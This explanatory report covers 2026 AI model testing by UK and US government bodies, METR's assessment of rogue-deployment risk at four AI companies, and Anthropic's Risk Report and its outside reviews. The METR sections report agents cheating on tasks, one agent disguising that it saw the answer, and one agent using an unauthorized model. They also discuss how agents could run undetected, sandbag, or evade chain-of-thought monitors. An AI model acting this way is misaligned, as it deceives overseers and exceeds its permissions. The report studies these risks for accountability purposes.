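|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 1 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3 | Yes |
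| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 22 | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | September 22 | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9 | Yes |

The test of GPT-6 Astra could be consistent with the American policy, since US agencies may have tested the model first. A short delay to the British test would matter little if companies then waited for its results. If they release a model as soon as the American review ends, the institute loses its chance to find problems before customers use the model.

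The institute lost less in practice in September than the headlines suggested. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident, so it could not have run them on Mythos 5.1 that month anyway. It could also use Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, but only with the safeguards on and too late to influence the release.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither company immediately commented. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access and said the two governments had worked closely on this. He said he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026)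 reports that he was more careful when asked how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The December results show that access resumed for at least Mythos 5.2, but not whether the institute ever received the September models or would receive the next model if the US government changed its position again.

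## The US government's testing agreements with AI companies

The US counterpart to the British institute is a small center in the Commerce Department that tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency. The department created it in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

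The institute reached its first agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. NIST announced that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with the British institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. The two institutes did publish joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, but the agreements do not seem to have required them to.

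Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 renaming as a break with the past. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) quotes him complaining of "censorship and regulations" and promising that they would no longer limit innovators. The testing itself changed less. The agreements had been voluntary under Biden too, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center kept evaluating models, although its focus was expected to shift from safety to faster AI development.

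### What the companies provide

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government test models before and after release and do related research. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

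The agreements also support tests in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer. For example, testers checking whether a model could help someone attack a particular military network may need details of that network that the company's staff aren't cleared to see. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through a task force that the center convenes.

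The announcement contains no minimum testing period and no promise that a company will wait for the results. It also does not mention weights, activations or training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the center gets white-box access. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so each company decides what to fix.

By that date the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST appears to count tests before and after release together, and it does not say how many models the tests covered or how many results it had published.

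Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page first showed an error message and later redirected visitors to the center's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. NIST has its own copy of the announcement, so the deletion removed little information from public view.

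At the time, Commerce officials and national security aides were sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models, according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. Lawfare reports that the national cyber director had proposed a new evaluation center under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

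### What government testers found in 2025

The fullest public evidence of what such access can achieve comes from the companies. On September 12, 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the American and British testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes initial consultations that grew into ongoing tests of the company's systems at various stages of development.

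eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* summarizes what the testers received: configurations that the public never gets, internal security information, early versions of safeguards, and data about classifiers. Classifiers here are programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. The testers used all this while looking for ways around the protections, and Anthropic changed its defenses in response to what they found.

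OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the company's account of the testing. According to a summary in LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI Partnership Strengthens AI Security Through Joint Red-Teaming* (2025), the tests covered ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, and safeguards against biological misuse. They revealed vulnerabilities, and fixes followed quickly.

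The British institute gave much of the credit to access. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that the institute's update highlighted the deep access to systems that developers had provided. This is plausible because a tester who knows how a classifier works can look for requests it is likely to miss, and a flaw in an early safeguard is easier to fix than one in a finished product.

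But these collaborations were not experiments, and unlike the study of hidden objectives, they had no comparison team with only black-box access. A patient outsider with an ordinary account might have found some of the flaws. Others might have been very hard to find without inside information, which would make them less urgent, though still worth fixing.

The public learned about these flaws from the companies that had them. NIST announced that the center had identified security issues in both companies' systems, then referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details of the improvements. The UK AI Security Institute did the same. Letting a company fix a flaw before anyone describes it makes sense, because an early description would help attackers. But when companies do the reporting, readers cannot tell whether the testers also found problems that the companies left unfixed or chose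 not to mention.

### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal's unnamed sources said the pause would last while the government carried out an executive order on AI that Trump had signed the week before. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

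The pause applied to publication, and Gizmodo reports that the center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected two and a half weeks later in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) had expertise the government needed, but he asked them to let the center publish its research where possible, because open findings help other researchers and businesses.

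Budd cited the center's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026, as useful public work because they warned businesses about security vulnerabilities. Budd calls these models open source, and outside researchers can usually download and test such models without an agreement with the developer. The center had therefore been most informative about models for which its special access mattered least. The halt ended a useful service, but even before it, the public had not been learning much from the center about unreleased American models.

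The pause also lasted beyond August 1, the order's last deadline for the new testing arrangements. The center was still not publishing its research in November.

### The order and the unpublished framework

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of testing arrangements for the most advanced models. The Commerce Department had been running such tests since 2024, but the order gave it only a consulting role, through NIST.

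These agencies had 60 days to complete two tasks. They had to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
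- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If those partners then have the model for a month before everyone else, the government's review could end well before the public launch, and the company might still be changing the model.

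The order's threshold also covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet it, although the center could still test such a model under its own agreements.

Nothing in the order authorizes a mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Companies still had some reason to cooperate, because that June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists this among several government reviews that summer.

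The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, their staff went through the framework at the White House, along with staff from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others.

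Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered model as one with private weights, state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but said the framework did not clearly define the last two. Various officials would review the models, with no single agency in charge. The models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close to release as possible.

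Test results from a nearly finished model are more likely to apply to the version customers get, but testing that late leaves the company less time to fix serious problems.

Secondhand accounts also leave basic points unclear. Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company could not make full use of a powerful new model internally while the government tests it, which would be a significant restriction. But the order calls for protection against insider risks when the government has a model, so "employees" might instead mean government employees. The text itself would probably settle the question.

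The exclusion of models with public weights caused another dispute. It spares their developers a review but leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Nolan reports that some companies releasing such models feared customers would prefer rivals whose products seemed government-approved. Because these companies had not seen the existing rules, they could not easily argue for different rules.

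The secrecy drew complaints from people who disagree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street saw the beginnings of a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-sponsored a bill to give the job to civilians, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

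CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration nevertheless declined, in a letter from Cairncross's office, to produce key documents.

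### The center moves closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this plan to The Information, a technology news site. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the center about six months earlier, so they already had some influence over it.

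ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, cites two former government officials who said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House could politicize decisions on matters such as biological weapons, and that the center might change or soften its findings to please AI companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

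The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was its director for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in as director.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It instead issued a statement that discussed Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. In September, Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration had not explained how it would check on them.

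The center was never fully independent of the president, because the commerce secretary works for him. Britain's institute is also part of a government department. The change is more worrying because it came after the center stopped publishing. Without regular reports on its methods and results, other researchers have no way to notice a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence.

Much of the control is also concentrated in Cairncross's office. He helped halt the center's reports, and his office withheld the framework documents and asked companies to keep new models from Britain until American agencies had tested them. Under the October plan, he would also supervise some of the people responsible for the tests.

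### How much needs to be secret

| Part of the US testing scheme | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|
| The executive order | The full text |
| The tests of hacking ability | Nothing, because they are classified |
| The threshold for a covered model | Nothing, unless the government shares it with them |
| The voluntary framework | Press accounts, mostly from unnamed sources |
| The center's evaluations of models | Reports from before the halt in June 2026 |

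The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. Publishing the hacking tasks would spoil them as tests and could show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and because they share their models voluntarily, they could stop if the center revealed too much. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

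None of this explains why the framework has to stay private. The order does not classify it, and the official who defended its secrecy to Axios gave no security reason. Publishing it would let companies and their competitors all read the rules and comment on them more usefully, and would help members of Congress judge whether a voluntary scheme was enough.

The British institute's published results also suggest that testers can report some findings without losing companies' cooperation. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars, analyze the damage and share the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect because crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash, but much information about AI tests is just as harmless.

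Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure. If their assessments stayed classified, the public would still have to rely on the government's account of the results.

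Under a voluntary scheme, a company could release a new model even after the center warned that the model could break into hospital networks, and its customers might never hear of the warning. A short public record for each model would make this harder to hide. It could list the version tested, the test dates, the kind of access the center had, and whether serious problems remained at release. The center could wait until launch day to publish the record, to avoid revealing an unreleased product, and could leave out the details of any flaw the company had not yet fixed.

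## METR's 2026 assessment of four AI companies

On May 19, 2026, METR published a report on whether AI agents working inside four AI companies could start running on their own, without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR private access to the most capable models they were using internally, and none of them had the right to approve what it wrote.

### A nonprofit that depends on access

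METR, pronounced "meter", studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It split off from another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in December 2023. Most of its money comes from donations, and it accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. The companies give it free use of their models, which it relies on for engineering as well as tests. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times the US center's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years.

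METR had much weaker terms when it first tested leading models. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access a proper evaluation needs.

### Why METR assessed companies

Outside testers usually examine one model shortly before its release. But the advocacy group Secure AI Now points out in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that companies often use their best models internally for months before the public gets them. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR argued that companies should also publish their policies for managing the risks of models they use only internally.

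A test of the model alone also leaves out the company's own security. An agent that is fairly harmless at a company where a person approves each of its commands might be much more dangerous at one where it inherits a researcher's access to the computing cluster. METR therefore assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a new model was about to come out.

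### How the pilot worked

The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their raw chains of thought. Each company also answered questions about what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

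Some of the published answers are vague. Secure AI Now quotes Google as saying that it used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", and Anthropic as saying that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code. Neither answer includes how often an agent worked for hours with nobody watching, which would be more relevant to METR's question.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. After that, METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication but told them it was not asking for approval. In response to their feedback, it made minor edits to correct details or add information.

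This improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports for a company's approval. The new arrangement did not immediately become standard, since Anthropic could still veto the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October.

METR also has to keep companies' secrets from most of its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a code name. This makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer colleagues can check the analysis.

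### What METR concluded

METR defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

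METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an explainer from a nonprofit that covers AI risk, gives an example of this unevenness. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and it earned nothing in any of four attempts.

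A rogue agent has to get many steps right in a row to stay hidden. In an invented example, an agent that needs 50 steps and has a 98% chance of getting through each one unnoticed would get through all 50 about 36% of the time (0.98^50). At 99.5% per step, it would do so about 78% of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore greatly improve an agent's chances. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

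Most of the evidence about motive is evidence of cheating. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived people or both, and it found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. One agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspiciously precise. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular older model, but the account had run out of credit, so it used a free model it found online instead. That offense is fairly mild, but an agent short of computing power could have the same reason to take more than it was given.

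METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours therefore goes further than the evidence when it says that models could run small rogue deployments "to pursue their own goals", and it omits METR's qualifier "plausibly".

As for opportunity, agents often had permissions comparable to an employee's, and METR was not aware of any company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions. Companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. In judging them, METR drew partly on an exercise in which one of its researchers tested Anthropic's system from inside the company. Access to model weights was more tightly controlled at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve it, according to 80,000 Hours.

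The reassuring half of METR's conclusion assumes that the company is already investigating its agents. An agent that could not survive an investigation might still do some damage before anyone had a reason to start one.

### Evidence that only the companies had

| Question | Evidence available to other outsiders | Evidence that came from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What could agents do? | Tests of public models and accounts of their performance in real work | Access to the best internal models, and accounts of how staff used them |
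| Would they misbehave? | Incidents in system cards, and cheating by public models in tests | Incidents that companies reported to METR privately |
| Could they get away with it? | Tests of how well public models manage without written reasoning | Details of models' architecture and of how companies monitored agents |

An outsider with an ordinary account could have reached much of METR's finding about motive, because public models also cheat on hard tasks. The private incidents strengthened the case, but the companies decided which ones to report. The total of 44 also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs it came from.

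METR could not have answered the question about opportunity from system cards or API access, because these don't show an outsider what an agent is allowed to do on a company's own computers or who reviews a monitor's alarms.

The details of the models' architecture were particularly useful. A typical language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so long reasoning has to pass through the text it writes. A company could build a model that carried its reasoning forward internally, and a monitor that read only the text would miss much of it. From these details, METR concluded that none of the four companies' most capable models could reason at length without a chain of thought, which gave it good reason to expect that monitors reading the chain of thought would work on hard tasks. Queries alone would have given weaker evidence, because a model that does badly without written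 reasoning may be underperforming on purpose.

The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If they had, a legible chain of thought might reveal little about how the model reached its answer. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the models' architecture because it relies on the companies' word.

METR's conclusion applies to models from early 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's December results on unwritten reasoning suggest that monitors may have lost some of this advantage since then.

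### Leaving without a trace

One of the main weaknesses METR lists in its pilot is that a company could withdraw without public notice at any time until it approved non-public information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before that approval, so a company could read METR's assessment of it and then leave.

If five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had left after reading its private report, the public report would have covered only the other four and given readers too favorable a picture of the industry. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms were designed to hide any such withdrawal. The option to leave could also affect the companies that stayed, because METR had to negotiate disclosures with them while they could still withdraw.

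METR says it offered the silent exit partly to maintain good working relationships with companies. Without it, the pilot might have had fewer participants, or none. A better compromise would be to let companies leave but publish the names of those that had started. Some companies might then refuse to start, but outsiders would learn much less about a company's safety from a refusal than from a departure after a bad private report.

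### Redactions that readers could not see

Companies could also remove non-public information about themselves or have METR make it anonymous. METR mentioned such changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. In the report's summary, METR says that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to those conclusions. But the companies had removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where.

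If the missing details supported METR's claims, the evidence it saw was somewhat stronger than the evidence it published. Readers have to take this on trust, and they cannot check whether they would have made the same judgment. METR also admits that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, again partly to preserve its relationships. In its later study of AI research at Anthropic, METR handled redactions better by listing the important evidence it could not discuss.

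Ajeya Cotra, who led the pilot with Hjalmar Wijk, later proposed a standard that the pilot did not fully meet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. She therefore called for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Otherwise, she argued, companies could get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. Deciding whether a redaction is important also takes this kind of difficult judgment.

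### Claims that METR held back

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment." That is a good reason to drop a claim, but METR doesn't say whether it checked that it was equally strict with flattering claims. If it removed weak criticism and kept weak praise, the report as a whole could be too favorable to the companies even if each decision looked reasonable.

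METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This was probably a bigger loss to the public than the missing claims. METR found that monitoring systems varied in quality, and a ranking would have put pressure on the company with the worst system. Customers and lawmakers would have wanted to know which company that was.

However, a ranking based on this pilot might have been unfair. Anthropic had let a researcher test its monitoring from the inside, so METR knew more about its faults than about its rivals'. 80,000 Hours warns against concluding that Anthropic was unusually vulnerable. Ranking the companies anyway would have taught them that it was safest to reveal as little as possible. A fair comparison would require the same access and the same tests at every company, which METR could not demand in a voluntary pilot.

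### Why METR stands by its findings

METR maintains that its conclusions still hold. The companies could remove facts about themselves but could not change its overall judgment, and METR says the claims it dropped were not central. It also published an uncomfortable conclusion about all four companies. METR adds that its broad access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It still wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must show the assessor and the public.

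The weaknesses METR lists seem unlikely to undermine its main finding, that the agents could start a small rogue deployment. Most of them would tend to make the companies look better, so if anything METR understated that ability. They cast more doubt on the claim that the agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment, because a company might have hidden or removed evidence against it. The agents' poor performance on METR's own tests independently supports that claim, although an agent might underperform on those tests.

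Other critics doubt METR's independence more generally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

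METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has also said that METR and similar groups felt "woefully under-resourced" and were struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments wanted (quoted in Haggstrom, 2026, *The situation we are in*). The $71 million should help with staffing, but donations cannot give METR the right to enter a company.

A reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was a fair description of the pilot. By October it was slightly less true, because companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, and Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. A company that has publicly made such a promise would find it awkward to turn away every evaluator, but it could still replace METR with one it found easier to work with.

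## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and its outside reviews

For its pilot, METR collected evidence from four companies and wrote the assessment itself. Anthropic writes its own risk reports, in which it argues how large the risks from its models are. METR then reviews parts of that argument, usually with material the public doesn't get. In autumn 2026, METR reviewed two sections of the same report with very different amounts of access.

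Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on August 14, covers models up to July 15 and is 186 pages long. Much of it is argument, whereas a system card consists mostly of test results. Anthropic defends eight claims to show that the risk from misalignment is low. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they have kept hidden, that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere. It also argues that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in particular situations is low, and that safeguards such as automated monitoring of internal use would probably limit that harm.

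Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and their abilities could change suddenly as they get larger. The section also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model might well find a gap in the argument, but it cannot independently review a document about whether it can be trusted.

### The earlier reports

Anthropic (2025) started with a pilot report on sabotage risk as of early summer 2025, which concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed that October. Anthropic said it removed text from the public version because some of it could have helped people misuse the models, and some was commercially sensitive without being useful enough to the public to justify revealing it. The company showed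 METR and an internal team everything it had removed and asked both whether the removals were appropriate, which is a useful check because people who see only the public version can't judge that.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The review combined public evidence, including METR's own measurements of the model, with material from Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of that material, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

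METR used the same material again in May, when it reviewed the section on automating research and development (R&D) in the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but judged that the section did not adequately support it.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had few respondents, coarse questions and a framing that could influence the answers. METR's earlier research also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. In its summary of the results, Anthropic counted one missing answer as negative, a small error that matters more with so few respondents.

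METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research. This became the main subject of METR's work that autumn.

METR would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. By May, a careful outsider could therefore find stronger evidence for the conclusion than the company had presented in February.

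METR published two versions of this review, one covering the report as METR first received it and one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended the first to readers. If it had published only the second, Anthropic could have fixed the section without readers knowing that the first attempt was inadequate.

### What Anthropic volunteered in August

The August report disclosed facts that outsiders could not have found by querying the models, including a long gap in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests that could help someone build such a weapon, and it released the first models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' chats until April 2026. About 400,000 chats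 a day went unfiltered during those eleven months.

Someone testing the public product in those months would have learned nothing about the contractors' traffic. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while the classifiers were still off for contractors, but the company had not noticed the gap, so reviewers of its documents would have missed it too. A reviewer who works only from a company's account of its safeguards will miss the problems the company has missed, even with the unredacted version.

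According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security perspective, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap. Anthropic's report is so long that an important admission is easy to miss. Most news coverage led with the higher rating for misalignment rather than the gap, which The Next Web considered the most serious thing in the document.

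Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, a model it had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. An outsider who judged the company by its products would have underestimated what its staff could already use. An unreleased model also has no release-day system card, so a periodic report that covers internal models fills a gap.

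Anthropic disclosed much of this voluntarily. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been skeptical of these reports and had changed his mind. He became somewhat more positive about the company, on the assumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it." Public readers cannot test that assumption, though METR could test a small part of it because it had the internal version.

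### A review based on the document alone

On October 20, METR published a review of the misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. After hearing from the company, METR made minor changes, including an improvement to its methodology, but did not change any conclusions.

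METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for agreeing determines how long the conclusion will hold. Safeguards that keep the risk low might still do so with a somewhat stronger model. But if the risk is low because the models aren't yet capable of causing a catastrophe, the argument for low risk gets weaker with every improvement, and Anthropic's models were improving quickly.

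The public version left out some examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn METR's conclusion about overall risk, but they concerned one of the main safeguards Anthropic's argument depends on, and leaving them out made that safeguard look stronger than it was. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it, and a future model might learn from it. Even so, Anthropic could have said publicly that the withheld examples pointed to weaker monitoring.

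METR had only the document, so it could check whether the evidence supported the argument, but not whether Anthropic had left other evidence out of the internal version too. To check that, METR would have needed to see records and question staff.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR had that kind of access for its work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, or about half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

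The data also included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's metrics. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. In AI auditing terms, it had unusually strong outside-the-box access but no black-box access to the newest models. This access suited the question, because talking to a model would not reveal how fast its developer is progressing. But METR had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models.

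On November 5, METR published its assessment of the acceleration and a review of the August report's section on automated R&D. In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

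### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

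The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate of 1.97, but it would also have been true of an acceleration of 1.2. At 1.2, a company does a little over 14 months' worth of research in a year, compared with almost 24 months' worth at 1.97. A reader could not tell which figure was closer to the truth, or that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

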